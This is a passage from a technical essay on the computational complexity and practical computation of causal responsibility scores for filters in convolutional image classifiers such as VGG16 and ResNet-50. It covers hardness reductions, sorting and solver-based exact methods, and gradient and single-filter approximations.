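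The coNP result applies to filters if we treat each input as a switch that turns one of a layer's filters on or off for a fixed image. A switch is then unnecessary if removing its filter never changes the label, whichever other filters are also removed, and such a filter scores 0. Because ReLU networks can simulate any circuit, there is probably no fast general way to confirm that a filter scores 0.

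### From neurons to filters

A multilayer perceptron is a special case of a convolutional network, so some of these theorems extend directly to convolutional filters, although none is about them. If the image has a single pixel and every filter is one pixel wide, each filter produces one number, just as a neuron does, and removing the filter removes the neuron. The search over filters in all layers is therefore at least as hard as the search over the corresponding neurons. Adolfi and colleagues similarly argue that their results are relevant to transformers, which contain multilayer perceptrons.

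This doesn't prove that the search within one layer is hard, since restricting a hard problem can make it easy. But we can adapt the guards reduction directly to a single layer.

A building with six junctions, A to F, and five corridors, AB, AC, AD, DE and DF, can be encoded in a network. The layer has one filter per junction, with weights chosen so that each filter outputs 1 on the image. The next layer has one unit per corridor, which adds the outputs of the filters at the corridor's two ends, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The unit for AB therefore outputs 1 when filters A and B are both present, and 0 if either is removed. The score of the class "unwatched" is the sum of the five units' outputs, and the score of the class "watched" is fixed at 0.5.

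With all filters present, "unwatched" scores 5 against 0.5. Removing A switches off three units, which lowers the score to 2 and leaves the label unchanged. Removing D as well lowers the score to 0, and the label flips. In general, removing a set of filters flips the label exactly when guards at those junctions would watch every corridor, so the smallest set that flips the label is the smallest vertex cover.

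Here that set is {A, D}, which gives A and D a responsibility of 1/2. B and C get 1/3 from the subset-minimal set {B, C, D}, and E and F get 1/3 from {A, E, F}.

The same construction works for any building, and the network is always monotone because adding a guard never leaves a corridor unwatched. The different versions of the responsibility score therefore agree on this network. The highest score in a layer is one divided by the size of the smallest flipping set, so a fast way to compute scores would also be a fast way to find the smallest number of guards. Computing the scores for one convolutional layer is therefore NP-hard, even for monotone images and with only one layer of ReLU units between the filters and the class scores. VGG16 has two such layers above its last convolutional layer. ResNet-50 has none above its last block, where the class scores are plain sums over the channels,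 so this argument doesn't apply there.

The reduction from vertex cover leaves open the possibility that small filter sets can be found efficiently, because vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable. Each uncovered edge needs at least one of its two endpoints in the cover, so a search can try each endpoint in turn and repeat with the edges that remain. For a cover of at most ten vertices, this makes at most 1,024 branches, whatever the size of the graph.

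This shortcut is no longer available if each unit takes input from a larger group of filters instead of a pair. For a group of g filters, the unit adds their outputs, subtracts g − 1 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 only while the whole group is present. A flipping set must now contain at least one filter from every group. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting set problem, which is W[2]-hard in the size of the set, a stronger result than W[1]-hardness. It is also a standard result that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a hitting set within a constant factor of the smallest unless P = NP.

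Both results also apply to filters. Within one layer, the general search stays intractable even when the flipping set is small, and no fast method is guaranteed to estimate the highest score in every layer to within, say, a factor of ten.

### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

NP-hardness requires only that the search be hard for some networks, and the networks in the proofs are built to encode puzzles, such as where to place guards. The proofs therefore don't establish that the search is hard for networks trained for practical tasks. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their work, and suggest looking for parameters that better describe how hard a kind of model is to interpret in practice.

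The theorems describe how search time grows as networks get larger, so they don't determine whether a particular search is practical. For example, if every score we want depends on sets of at most three filters, the sweep through VGG16's last layer takes 37 minutes. The theorems also treat the network as part of the input, which can change each time. A researcher, however, usually has one network and many images, and could in principle do a lot of work on that network once and reuse the results.

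Trained models can also have structure that makes an exact answer easy to compute. Simas gives the example of a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values, which makes about 4.3 billion possible inputs. On the 510 distinct inputs held out for testing, 11 blocks are enough to preserve every prediction, but preserving every prediction over all possible inputs takes 15. The classifier is a decision tree whose leaves divide the possible inputs into boxes with one prediction each, so comparing the boxes proves the second figure without checking every input. A convolutional network has no such list of boxes, so the example doesn't show that filters have helpful structure.

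Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure, such as redundancy, that makes these searches easier, but they think the evidence so far counts against this. Existing methods often return circuits that aren't minimal or that stop matching the network's behaviour on other inputs, and their performance varies a lot between tasks. One such method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, deletes one component at a time as long as the behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues consider it well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones.

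This is fairly weak evidence of hardness. A poor result from one heuristic may only mean that the heuristic is poor, and these methods don't look for the smallest flipping set of a convolutional layer. The theorem ruling out fast methods that err on only a few inputs doesn't show that the search is hard for trained networks either. "Few" is relative to all possible networks and inputs, so some fast method could still be correct on all the trained ones.

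The parameterised results are harder to dismiss because they show that a small flipping set and a shallow network, the natural candidates, are not enough to make the search easy. Anyone who thinks the search is easy on trained networks has to name another property that makes it so.

Trained networks may also have the kind of overlapping redundancy found in the hard networks. In the guards network, any two filters joined by a corridor can keep the label by themselves, and these pairs overlap. Similarly, a trained network might well recognise a dalmatian by its ears and spots, its spots and tail, or its ears and muzzle. The smallest flipping set is easy to find when there are only a handful of such groups, but may not be when there are hundreds. Finding out how many a real layer has for a real image requires running searches on trained networks.

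## Cases where an exact answer can be computed

Each class score in ResNet-50 is a weighted sum of the averages of the 2,048 final channels, with different weights for each class. No nonlinear function follows the averaging, so the smallest flipping set is easy to find.

### Sorting the contributions

Let a(i) be the average of channel i, w(y, i) its weight in the score of the predicted class y, and w(r, i) its weight in the score of a rival class r. The lead of y over r is

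**L(r) = b(y) − b(r) + the sum over all filters i of (w(y, i) − w(r, i)) · a(i)**,

where b(y) and b(r) are constants that don't depend on the image. Each term of the sum is one filter's contribution to the lead over r. Removing the filter subtracts exactly that term, whichever other filters are also missing. A set of filters therefore flips the label when its contributions to the lead over at least one rival add up to more than that lead.

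The smallest such set takes three steps to find:

1. For each rival, sort the filters by their contribution to the lead over it, largest first.
2. Go down the list, adding up contributions until the total exceeds the lead, and count the filters used.
3. Choose the rival with the lowest count. The filters at the top of its list are a smallest flipping set.

This procedure applies Barceló and colleagues' method for perceptron inputs once for each rival, and it works for the same reason.

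The rival with the lowest count need not be the runner-up. In this small example the image shows a dalmatian, and "setter" is the class closest behind:

| | Lead over "setter" | Lead over "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Total lead | 8 | 9 |
| Contribution of A | 4 | 1 |
| Contribution of B | 3 | 6 |
| Contribution of C | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of D | 1 | −2 |

Three filters must be removed for "setter" to overtake "dalmatian", since removing A and B together subtracts only 7. "Cow" overtakes it after two removals, because removing B and C subtracts 10. The smallest set of filters whose removal changes the prediction is therefore {B, C}.

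For ResNet-50, the method computes about 2 million contributions (999 rivals times 2,048 filters) and sorts them with about 20 million comparisons, which takes a fraction of a second. The sweep takes 40 hours to check the triples of filters in the same layer and would take about 10^15 years to check the sets of ten.

The method doesn't require the network to be monotone. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the lead is 3, and filters a, f and b contribute 5, 2 and −3. Sorting puts a first, so the method finds {a} immediately. Filter b, which supports the rival class, comes last and doesn't affect the result.

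The method also works for other kinds of removal. If a channel's value is replaced with its average over many images instead of zero, its contribution becomes the weight difference times the gap between the original value and that average. Zeroing the last convolution's output before the shortcut adds its values also changes the contributions, but each is still a fixed amount because the addition and the ReLU after it act on each channel separately.

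VGG16 has two ReLU layers between its last filters and its class scores, so a filter's contribution depends on which other filters are present. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 3 from filter f, 3 from filter g and a constant −2, and so outputs 4. Removing either filter lowers the output by 3, but removing both lowers it by 4, not 6. Another unit, which feeds a rival class's score, might receive −3 from each filter and a constant 3. It outputs 0 when either or both filters are present, but 3 when both are gone. Either filter alone is enough to hold this unit at 0, which a list of single contributions would not show. ConvNeXt-Tiny has a milder form of the problem. It rescales all the averages by their common spread between its averaging step and its linear layer, so removing one filter slightly changes what the others contribute.

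### Why single filters stay hard

Sorting gives the highest score in the layer, 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest flipping set. It also shows which filters have that score, namely those whose contribution, added to the m − 1 largest other contributions, exceeds the lead for some rival. For every other filter, the score depends on the smallest *subset-minimal* set containing it, which sorting doesn't find.

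Suppose a two-class network has four filters that contribute 6, 6, 6 and 1 to the predicted class's lead, and the label flips once the removed contributions total at least 12. Removing any two of the first three filters flips the label, so each of those three scores 1/2. The fourth filter scores 0, even though removing it always lowers the lead. A higher score would require a set of other filters whose contributions total exactly 11, but the other three contribute 6 each, so their totals are always multiples of 6.

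If the label flips at 13 instead, two sixes are no longer enough, but two sixes and the 1 are, so all four filters score 1/3. A slightly larger lead raises the fourth filter from no responsibility to the same responsibility as filters that contribute six times as much.

Game theorists have studied this problem in voting. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) gives the standard definition of a weighted voting game, in which each player has a weight and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. The usual example is a company's shareholders. A player is pivotal for a losing coalition that would win if the player joined. In the four-filter case, the contributions are the weights, 12 is the quota, the flipping sets are the winning coalitions, and a contingency for a filter is a coalition for which that filter is pivotal.

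A player who is never pivotal is called a dummy. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) proves that a player is a dummy exactly when no minimal winning coalition contains them, which is the condition for a responsibility of 0. It also cites Matsui and Matsui's proof that identifying dummies in weighted voting games is NP-hard. This result applies to filters because a linear layer can reproduce any such game. Each player becomes a filter whose channel averages 1, the player's weight becomes the filter's weight difference between the two classes, and the constants put the lead just below the quota. So even in a layer where sorting finds the smallest flipping set, no polynomial-time method computes every filter's score unless P = NP.

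The Penrose–Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that appears in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, also gives dummies a score of 0. Unlike responsibility, the index depends on how many coalitions a player is pivotal for.

### A table for small whole numbers

The hardness comes from weights with many digits. If the contributions are small positive whole numbers and there is only one rival, dynamic programming finds a filter's exact score. Let T be the total at which the label flips and d the contribution of filter f.

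1. Make a table with one entry for each total from 0 to T − 1. The entry for a total will hold the fewest filters, not counting f, whose contributions add up to it. At the start, the entry for 0 is 0 and the rest are "impossible".
2. Take the other filters one at a time. For a filter that contributes w, go through the totals t from T − 1 down to w. If the entry for t − w plus one is lower than the entry for t, write it there.
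3. When all the filters are done, find the lowest entry among the totals from T − d to T − 1. That is k, and f scores 1/(1 + k). If all those entries are "impossible", f scores 0.

For the filter that contributes 1 in the example, the table covers 0 to 11, and the three filters that contribute 6 fill only the entries for 0 and 6. Step 3 uses only the entry for 11, which is "impossible". For a filter that contributes 6, step 3 uses the entries for 6 to 11. The entry for 6 is one filter, so k is 1.

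The number of steps is about the number of filters times T. *A General Framework for Computing the Nucleolus Via Dynamic Programming* (2020) uses tables of this size for another voting-game problem, dividing a payoff among the players, and Barceló and colleagues use a similar table to count the inputs that a perceptron accepts. This step count doesn't contradict the hardness result, because each extra digit in the weights makes T ten times larger.

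Real contributions aren't whole numbers, so they have to be rounded. With a lead of 8 points and contributions rounded to thousandths of a point, T is 8,000, and scoring all 2,048 filters takes about 34 billion additions and comparisons, which would take perhaps a minute. Rounding can put a set on the wrong side of the threshold. Two evaluations are enough to check a contingency that the table returns, but a score of 0 from rounded numbers doesn't prove that no contingency exists.

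Scores of exactly zero are probably rare among filters with a positive contribution in a trained layer. The 6, 6, 6, 1 example produces one because the sixes leave large gaps between their totals. A layer with 2,048 unequal contributions has 1.4 billion triples, and a filter scores above zero if even one set's total falls in the right interval. If the totals are that close together, most filters that miss the top score of 1/m will score 1/(m + 1), and the hard part of the computation will do little to distinguish them.

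The problem is harder with a thousand classes, because the contingency must keep the lead over all 999 rivals at once, and a table with 999 dimensions is infeasible. The problem can still be written as an integer programme, which minimises a quantity subject to linear conditions on whole-number variables, and general-purpose solvers exist for such programmes. Each filter gets a variable that is 1 if the filter is removed and 0 if not. The conditions are that f is removed, that the removed contributions exceed the lead over one chosen rival, and that, for every rival, the positive contributions of the removed filters other than f do not exceed the lead over that rival. The last condition ensures that no part of the contingency flips the label alone. The solver minimises the number of removals and is run once for each choice of rival, with no guarantee that it finishes quickly.

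### Pruning in a monotone network

Without an additive final layer, an exact search has to run the network, and the aim is to test many filter sets with each evaluation. On a monotone image, if removing a set of filters leaves the label unchanged, removing any subset of it does too. A single evaluation with 40 filters removed can therefore rule out about a trillion subsets as ways to change the label.

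In VGG16's last layer, one could divide the 512 filters into 32 groups of 16 and remove three groups at a time. There are 4,960 ways to choose the three groups, and every set of up to three filters lies inside at least one of them. If none of these removals flips the label, the check takes half a second instead of the 37 minutes needed to test every triple. Each removal that does flip the label contains 17,296 triples that still need checking. The method saves less time as the sets get larger, because removing most of a layer will usually flip the label.

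None of this is safe without monotonicity, as the cat-and-dog example showed.

### Hitting sets and the solver loop

On a monotone image, a set of filters H is a flipping set exactly when it is a hitting set of the sufficient sets, meaning that it shares at least one filter with each of them. If H shares no filter with some sufficient set, removing H leaves that sufficient set intact, which keeps the label. Conversely, if removing H keeps the label, the remaining filters form a sufficient set that shares no filter with H.

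A smallest flipping set is therefore a smallest hitting set of the sufficient sets. Listing all the sufficient sets would take as long as the original search, but a solver can start with none and collect them as it needs them:

1. Find a smallest set H that hits every sufficient set on the list. At the start the list is empty, and so is H.
2. Run the network with H removed.
3. If the label flips, stop. H is a smallest flipping set, because any flipping set has to hit everything on the list, and no smaller set does.
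4. If the label stays, the remaining filters are a sufficient set that H misses. Shrink it by deleting filters for as long as the label holds, add what is left to the list, and go back to step 1.

An integer-programming solver can do step 1, with the condition that, for each sufficient set, the variables of its filters add up to at least 1. Another option is a satisfiability solver, which decides whether true-or-false variables can meet a list of logical conditions, like "A or C is removed". A variant called MaxSAT also minimises the number of removals.

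Scoring a particular filter f takes two changes. H must always include f, and when H flips the label, the program also checks H without f. If the label now stays, H without f is a smallest contingency. If it still flips, f was a passenger, and the program adds a condition that forbids the flipping set it has just found among the other filters. In the four-filter layer where the label needs C and at least one of A and B, the loop for D runs as follows:

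| Filters removed | Result | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| D | label stays | remove A or C |
| D, A | label stays | remove B or C |
| D, C | flips, but also without D | do not remove C |
| D, A, B | flips, but also without D | do not remove both A and B |

No set meets all four conditions, which proves that D scores 0.

If the loop stops early, the size of H still gives an upper bound on the scores. If the smallest hitting set for the current list has nine filters, no set of eight or fewer flips the label, and no filter in the layer scores above 1/9. Direct search would have to test every set of up to eight filters to establish that bound. The worst case is still hard because step 1 is itself NP-hard and the list can grow exponentially. But solvers often handle hitting-set problems well in practice, and a trained layer might need only a short list.

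The loop gives wrong answers when the network isn't monotone. In the cat-and-dog example, {f} is sufficient, because removing a and b leaves the label at "cat". The loop would then include f in every set it tests, so it would never test {a}, the smallest set whose removal flips the label.

### Certified circuits in small networks

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this duality to trained image networks. They search for circuits, which are sets of filters or neurons sufficient to keep the correct class's score within a set distance of its original value for every image in a small neighbourhood of the given one. This condition is stricter than only keeping the label. Because they cannot test infinitely many images one by one, they use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs.

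The basic method goes through the components once and drops each one whose removal preserves the condition. The table compares the method's average results when it tests only the given images with its average results when it certifies the whole neighbourhood.

| Network | Components | Tested on the images only | Certified for the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 kept, 0.2 seconds | 19.2 kept, 50 minutes |
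| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 kept, 0.1 seconds | 29.6 kept, 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 kept, 0.01 seconds | 6.8 kept, 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 kept, 0.3 seconds | 15.8 kept, 10 minutes |

The circuits checked on the images alone are only slightly smaller than the certified ones, but they often fail on nearby inputs. On CIFAR-10, 46.5% of them met the condition throughout the neighbourhood, and on the runway images only 9.5% did. Hadad and colleagues also changed the condition on MNIST so that the predicted class had to keep half its margin over the runner-up, which is closer to keeping the label. The average circuit then shrank to 5.2 neurons when checked on the images alone and 12.0 when certified.

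Going through the components once gives a subset-minimal circuit if the condition is monotone, and Hadad and colleagues give a condition that is. They require the circuit to work for every value the removed components could take on a range of nearby images, instead of setting those components to zero. A component's real value is one of these, so restoring it only reduces the number of cases in which the circuit has to work. The proof assumes that values from different images can occur together in any combination, which may not hold for channels computed from a single image. The condition also changes what removal means, so the resulting sets don't give responsibility scores for setting components to zero.

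Hadad and colleagues tried the hitting-set method only on the MNIST network, with 50 images. They tested all sets of one, two and three neurons, skipping those that contained a set already known to break the condition. They then used a MaxSAT solver to find the smallest set that included at least one neuron from every breaking set. This took thousands of verifier calls per image, run on 14 parallel workers with a limit of 30 seconds per call. The size of the resulting set is a lower bound on the size of any circuit. In some runs the basic method's circuit matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. In others the circuit was larger, and the true minimum could be anywhere from the bound to the circuit's size.

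Most of that time was spent certifying neighbourhoods, which isn't necessary for computing a responsibility score. On CIFAR-10, the certified method took about 41 seconds per filter, compared with roughly 3 milliseconds when it tested only the images. A solver loop for flipping sets could use the faster test and might reach much larger layers, provided the network is monotone or nearly monotone on the image. Hadad and colleagues' experiments and theorems don't establish how often networks meet this condition when removing a filter means setting it to zero.

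### Exact search without monotonicity

An integer programme can avoid the monotonicity assumption by including the network itself. Each ReLU unit gets a yes-or-no variable that records whether its input is positive, and a few linear constraints force the unit's output to equal its input if so and zero otherwise. If the solver finishes, it has found the true minimum, whether or not the assumption holds. For VGG16's last convolutional layer, the programme would need 512 yes-or-no variables for the filters and 8,192 for the ReLU units above them.

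*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) includes this approach as a baseline, and it performed poorly even on problems with only ten yes-or-no inputs. The median run took 12 seconds on a network with 96 ReLU units. With 224 units, most runs hit the 180-second limit. With 480 or more, all of them did, including those on a network of 8,160 units, almost exactly as many as VGG16 would need. The task was harder than finding one smallest set, since the program had to list every minimal cause.

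Strobel and colleagues' own method searches over a network's input features, not its filters. The features can depend on each other, as when high expenses lead to a negative cash flow, and a given causal model describes how. Under the 2015 version of actual causation, a candidate cause comes with a contingency of other features held at their actual values. The method goes through the candidates in order of size and skips any that contain a cause it has already found. For each candidate it searches the contingencies by branch and bound:

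1. Leave every other feature undecided between following the causal model and staying at its actual value.
2. Compute guaranteed bounds on the network's output that cover all these possibilities together.
3. If the whole range leaves the outcome unchanged, discard the candidate's remaining possibilities in one go. If the whole range changes the outcome, the candidate is a cause.
4. If the range straddles the threshold, decide one feature both ways and repeat for each half.

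The method returns every minimal cause with a smallest contingency for each. On synthetic problems with a 480-unit network, the median times were:

| Input features | Strobel and colleagues' method | Exhaustive search | Integer programming | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 s | 4.2 s | over 180 s | 2.8 s |
| 20 | 5.8 s | 92 s | over 180 s | over 180 s |
| 28 | 34.5 s | over 180 s | over 180 s | over 180 s |
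| 34 | over 180 s | over 180 s | over 180 s | over 180 s |

Exhaustive search found the same causes in every run where it also finished. When Strobel and colleagues limited causes to eight features, some runs finished with as many as 56 features. But that limit would have excluded 41% of the 10,885 causes found in the unlimited runs. Responsibility scores depend only on the smallest cause containing each feature, so the limit would affect them less than that figure suggests.

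This speed wouldn't carry over to the filters of one layer, because branch and bound saves time on the contingencies, which matter only when some features depend on others. The filters in a layer don't affect each other, so letting a filter follow the model is the same as holding it at its actual value, and each candidate takes a single evaluation. The method is then the same as the earlier sweep through candidates by size.

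The program would gain something there only if it left the removals undecided and computed bounds on the class scores for many sets of filters at once. Across several layers, the contingencies would matter again, but channels hold continuous values, and Strobel and colleagues' guarantees cover only yes-or-no variables. They also tried computing tighter bounds, but each step took so much longer that the whole search got no faster.

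## Scoring filters one at a time

Testing only subsets of one filter takes the least computation of any substitute for a search over subsets. A program runs the network once with every filter in place, then removes each filter on its own, records how much the prediction changes and ranks the filters by that change. A layer of n filters takes n evaluations after the first run, or 512 for VGG16's last layer. At 10,000 evaluations a second, testing all the filters of ConvNeXt-Tiny takes about four seconds.

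Single-filter runs determine responsibility only for filters that flip the label on their own. All other filters are ranked by their individual effects, which depend on the quantity measured.

Suppose a two-class network scores "cat" 10 points above the other class, and filters f and g each contribute 5 points of that lead. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 99.995%. Removing either filter halves the lead but lowers the probability only to 99.3%, while removing both lowers it to 50%. The fall in probability from removing one filter therefore makes each look almost irrelevant, even though each supplies half the lead. The class score has a different weakness, because it ignores the other classes. A filter that adds 5 points to both "dalmatian" and "setter" has a large effect on the dalmatian score but none on its lead over "setter".

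### Ranking filters in a fitted model

In 2018, Narendra and colleagues ranked filters by removing them from a simplified substitute for the network. They built and used the substitute as follows:

1. Connect each filter to every filter in the layer before it, as in the original network.
2. Reduce each channel to a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared values. This number is zero only if the whole channel is zero.
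3. Run the original network on a set of images, including runs with a random 10% of a layer's filters set to zero. Fit a regression that predicts each filter's number from the numbers in the layer before.
4. Set one filter's number to zero in the substitute, pass the change up through the regressions, and record how far the accuracy over the images falls.

The ranking can only be as good as the substitute, and on CIFAR-10 its quality varied:

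| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 72.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 70.6% | 83.0% |

The LeNet-5 result, though it looks good, is a warning sign because a faithful copy would repeat the original's mistakes. Comparing the two models' predictions image by image would be a better check than comparing their accuracies. Narendra and colleagues also tried a cruder version that reduced each channel to one bit. The best regressions predicted those bits correctly 98.7% of the time on average, but the full substitute classified images worse than random guessing.

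Narendra and colleagues present their method as an alternative to deleting a filter, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy, which takes far more computation. But one can also set a channel to zero in the original network without retraining it. Compared with that, their method saves only some arithmetic for single removals, and it adds an error of unknown size. Its ranking also describes a filter's importance over a whole dataset, whereas a responsibility score applies to one image.

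### Responsibility and blame for filters

*Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Debbi, 2021) introduced CexCNN, which gives filters degrees of responsibility. Debbi uses these degrees as weights to find the parts of the image that contributed most to the decision, and to prune the less important filters.

CexCNN also uses blame, which Chockler and Halpern define as expected responsibility for someone who doesn't know which situation is real. If two situations are equally likely, and a voter has responsibility 1 in one and 1/3 in the other, the voter's blame is 2/3. CexCNN assigns blame to regions of the image. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, it projects the filters' responsibilities back onto the input and uses the regions with the most blame as the explanation.

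Neither Debbi's abstract nor the later accounts in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* and *SUNY* describe how CexCNN would find a filter's smallest contingency. An exact score requires that contingency for every filter that doesn't flip the label on its own. The number of subsets grows so fast that the weights could be exact for a wide layer only if the contingencies were very small or the layer had some structure that simplified the search.

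Researchers also use "responsible" more loosely. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) describes a search for the neurons most responsible for a fault, such as a biased prediction or a hidden backdoor. The search takes time proportional to the number of neurons, enough to score each neuron but not to search over sets of them.

### The fall in probability as a fingerprint

Debbi's *CausAdv* uses the single-filter effect on the probability as its measure and calls it "counterfactual information". For VGG16's last layer, each image has 512 of these values.

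The lists are used to detect altered images. Each class's reference image is the one the network classifies with the highest confidence. The main test compares an image's list with the lists of all 1,000 reference images, and the image passes if its predicted class is among the five best matches. The table gives the results for 6,000 ImageNet images, first unaltered and then after each of five standard untargeted attacks, which succeed if they cause any wrong label.

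| Version of the 6,000 images | Attack changed the label | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | | 4,211 |
| FGSM | 5,613 | 1,099 |
| PGD | 5,371 | 1,032 |
| BIM | 5,784 | 0 |
| C&W | 2,174 | 1,902 |
| Square | 3,451 | 2,041 |

This is a rather crude detector, since it raises a false alarm on 30% of unaltered images. But the result is evidence that single-filter effects carry real information. The five guesses included the right class for 4,211 of the 6,000 images, while five random guesses from a thousand classes would include it for about 30.

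The top-ranked filters vary more between images than the overall pattern does. Another test in *CausAdv* checks whether an image's strongest filters are also among the strongest for its reference image. At most 1,675 of the 6,000 unaltered images passed in any of three settings. A ranking from one image is therefore a poor guide to which filters matter most for another, even within the same class.

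On the BIM images, all 512 effects were zero, which *CausAdv* interprets as an absence of causal features. But the image affects the class scores only through the last convolutional layer, so that layer's filters must jointly produce whatever distinguishes one prediction from another.

A likely explanation is that the attack makes the network extremely confident. In a two-class network with a lead of 25 points, removing a filter that contributes 5 points changes the probability by about two billionths. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores both probabilities as exactly 1, so the recorded effect is zero. The PGD results fit this explanation. At the usual attack strength, removing filters had similar effects on PGD images and unaltered ones, but nearly all the effects on PGD images vanished when the strength doubled. Recording the lead as well as the probability would settle whether this explanation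 is correct.

### The gradient shortcut

One backward pass can estimate each filter's individual effect. A backward pass, which is also used to train networks, calculates how the output would respond to a small change in each internal value. It takes about twice as much computation as a forward run.

To derive the estimate, multiply the channel of each filter i by a gate g(i). The gate is 1 in the actual run and 0 when the filter is removed. Let S be the quantity of interest, such as the lead over a rival. A first-order expansion treats S as a straight line in the gate, with the slope it has at g(i) = 1:

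**S with filter i removed ≈ S − (slope of S with respect to g(i))**.

The single-filter effect is the difference between S before and after removal, so the slope itself is the estimate. The gate multiplies every value in the channel, so by the chain rule

**estimated effect of i = the sum over positions p of a(i, p) · ∂S/∂a(i, p)**,

where a(i, p) is the value of channel i at position p. The forward run supplies all the values and the backward pass all the slopes. The program multiplies them position by position and adds up the products within each channel.

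The gradient method saves little time for one layer and one image, where direct removal already takes a fraction of a second. For all 22,720 filters of ResNet-50 on 6,000 images, direct removal takes 136 million evaluations, or nearly four hours at the assumed rate. The gradient method takes the equivalent of about 18,000 evaluations, or about two seconds.

When S is a lead and the layer is ResNet-50's last, the estimate is exact, because the lead really is a straight line in each gate. The estimated effects are the contributions that the sorting method uses. For VGG16's last layer, S is a straight line only as long as no ReLU unit in the two layers above switches on or off. Removing a whole filter is a large change, and it can flip such a unit in either direction:

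- A unit receives 5 from the filter and a constant −2, so it outputs 3. The slope predicts a fall of 5, but the output can't go below zero and falls by only 3.
- A unit receives −5 from the filter and a constant 3, so it outputs 0. The slope is 0 because a tiny change leaves the unit off, but removing the filter raises the output to 3.

Scoring filters one at a time overstates the filter's effect on the unit in the first case and misses it entirely in the second. These errors may or may not partly cancel over thousands of units.

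Using the probability for S adds another error, because the softmax curve is almost flat when the network is confident (saturation). Suppose a two-class network has a lead of 10, and one filter contributes 8 of it. Based on the slope, removing that filter should lower the probability by 0.04 percentage points, but the actual drop is 12 percentage points, about 300 times as much. Applying the method to the lead avoids this error, but not the one from the ReLU units.

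Averaging the slope at several points as the gate moves from 1 to 0 can reduce both errors. With enough points, the average approaches the true effect, but each filter then needs its own series of runs, which takes more computation than removing it. If all the filters are scaled down together, one series of runs can cover all of them, but the resulting scores divide up the effect of removing every filter instead of measuring the effect of removing each one alone.

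### Testing the gradient estimates

Gradient methods are common in research on language models, which have so many components that removing each in turn is slow. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two gradient methods with CircuitLasso. This method records the activity of a model's components and fits sparse linear regressions between them, much as Narendra and colleagues did for filters. On 16 synthetic tasks with known circuits and one real task, CircuitLasso recovered the connections about as accurately as the gradient methods, with a fraction of the computation.

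The comparison covers which connections a method finds, so it doesn't measure the error in the estimated effect of removing a component. Language models also differ from image classifiers in ways that could change the result. For one convolutional layer, though, direct removal is fast enough that researchers can measure the error of the gradient estimates themselves, on a few hundred images, before using them.

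### Filters with backups

Even perfect single-filter effects would leave out what filters do in combination. Suppose filters a and b both detect a dog's ear, each outputs 1 on the image, and the layers above compute

**ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)**.

With both filters present, this is 2 − 1 = 1. With one removed, it is 1 − 0 = 1, and with both removed, it is 0. Removing either filter alone leaves every class score unchanged, so the effect on the label, the score and the probability is zero. The gradient is also zero, because a small change in a alters both terms by the same amount and they cancel. This is how A and B in the four-filter layer can score zero, just like the useless D.

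Removing a single redundant filter can still have a visible effect. Suppose the predicted label leads by 9 points, and each of five ear filters contributes 2 points to that lead. Removing one lowers the lead to 7, although the label flips only when all five are gone. Single-filter effects on the lead are therefore informative when the contributions of redundant filters add up, but not when the network needs only one of several.

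A ranking can also go wrong in a layer where contributions simply add up. In the earlier dalmatian example, the label leads "setter" by 8 points and "cow" by 9. If these are the only three classes, removing B, A, C or D alone lowers the probability of "dalmatian" by the following amounts:

| Filter removed | Lead over "setter" | Lead over "cow" | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 3 | 5.3 points |
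| A | 4 | 8 | 1.8 points |
| C | 6 | 5 | 0.9 points |
| D | 7 | 11 | under 0.1 points |

Removing B and A, the two filters with the largest single-filter effects, leaves "dalmatian" ahead of both rivals, but removing B and C makes "cow" win. C therefore has responsibility 1/2. A has twice C's single-filter effect, but removing A with any one other filter doesn't change the prediction, so its responsibility is at most 1/3. A mostly supports the lead over "setter", while B and C both support the lead over "cow", and removing those two is enough to reverse it.

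### How much redundancy trained networks have

An experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives some idea of how often backups occur. It uses 100 correctly classified test images from each of the ten classes and, for each class, sets the eight filters most closely associated with it to zero. Accuracy falls from 100% to 61.7%, compared with 96.4% when eight random filters are set to zero.

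The eight filters form a flipping set for 38.3% of the images. Any flipping set contains a subset-minimal one, so on each of these images at least one filter has responsibility 1/8 or more. The other images keep their label even when all eight filters that seem most specific to their class are removed. For "deer", removing the selected filters did only 4.7 points more damage than removing random ones.

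Backup filters would explain these results, but so would a poor choice of filters. The eight filters may be typical of a class but contribute little to the prediction for a particular image. Strongly amplifying eight filters associated with another class switched the prediction to that class in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. But a filter that can push the network towards "deer" when amplified may still be unnecessary for classifying an ordinary photograph of a deer.

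The many zero effects that *CausAdv* reports on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are also consistent with redundancy, though some could come from inactive filters or from rounding probabilities near 1.

A more direct test is to remove filters in pairs. If E(f) is the fall in the lead over a given rival when f alone is removed, the quantity

**E(f, g) − E(f) − E(g)**

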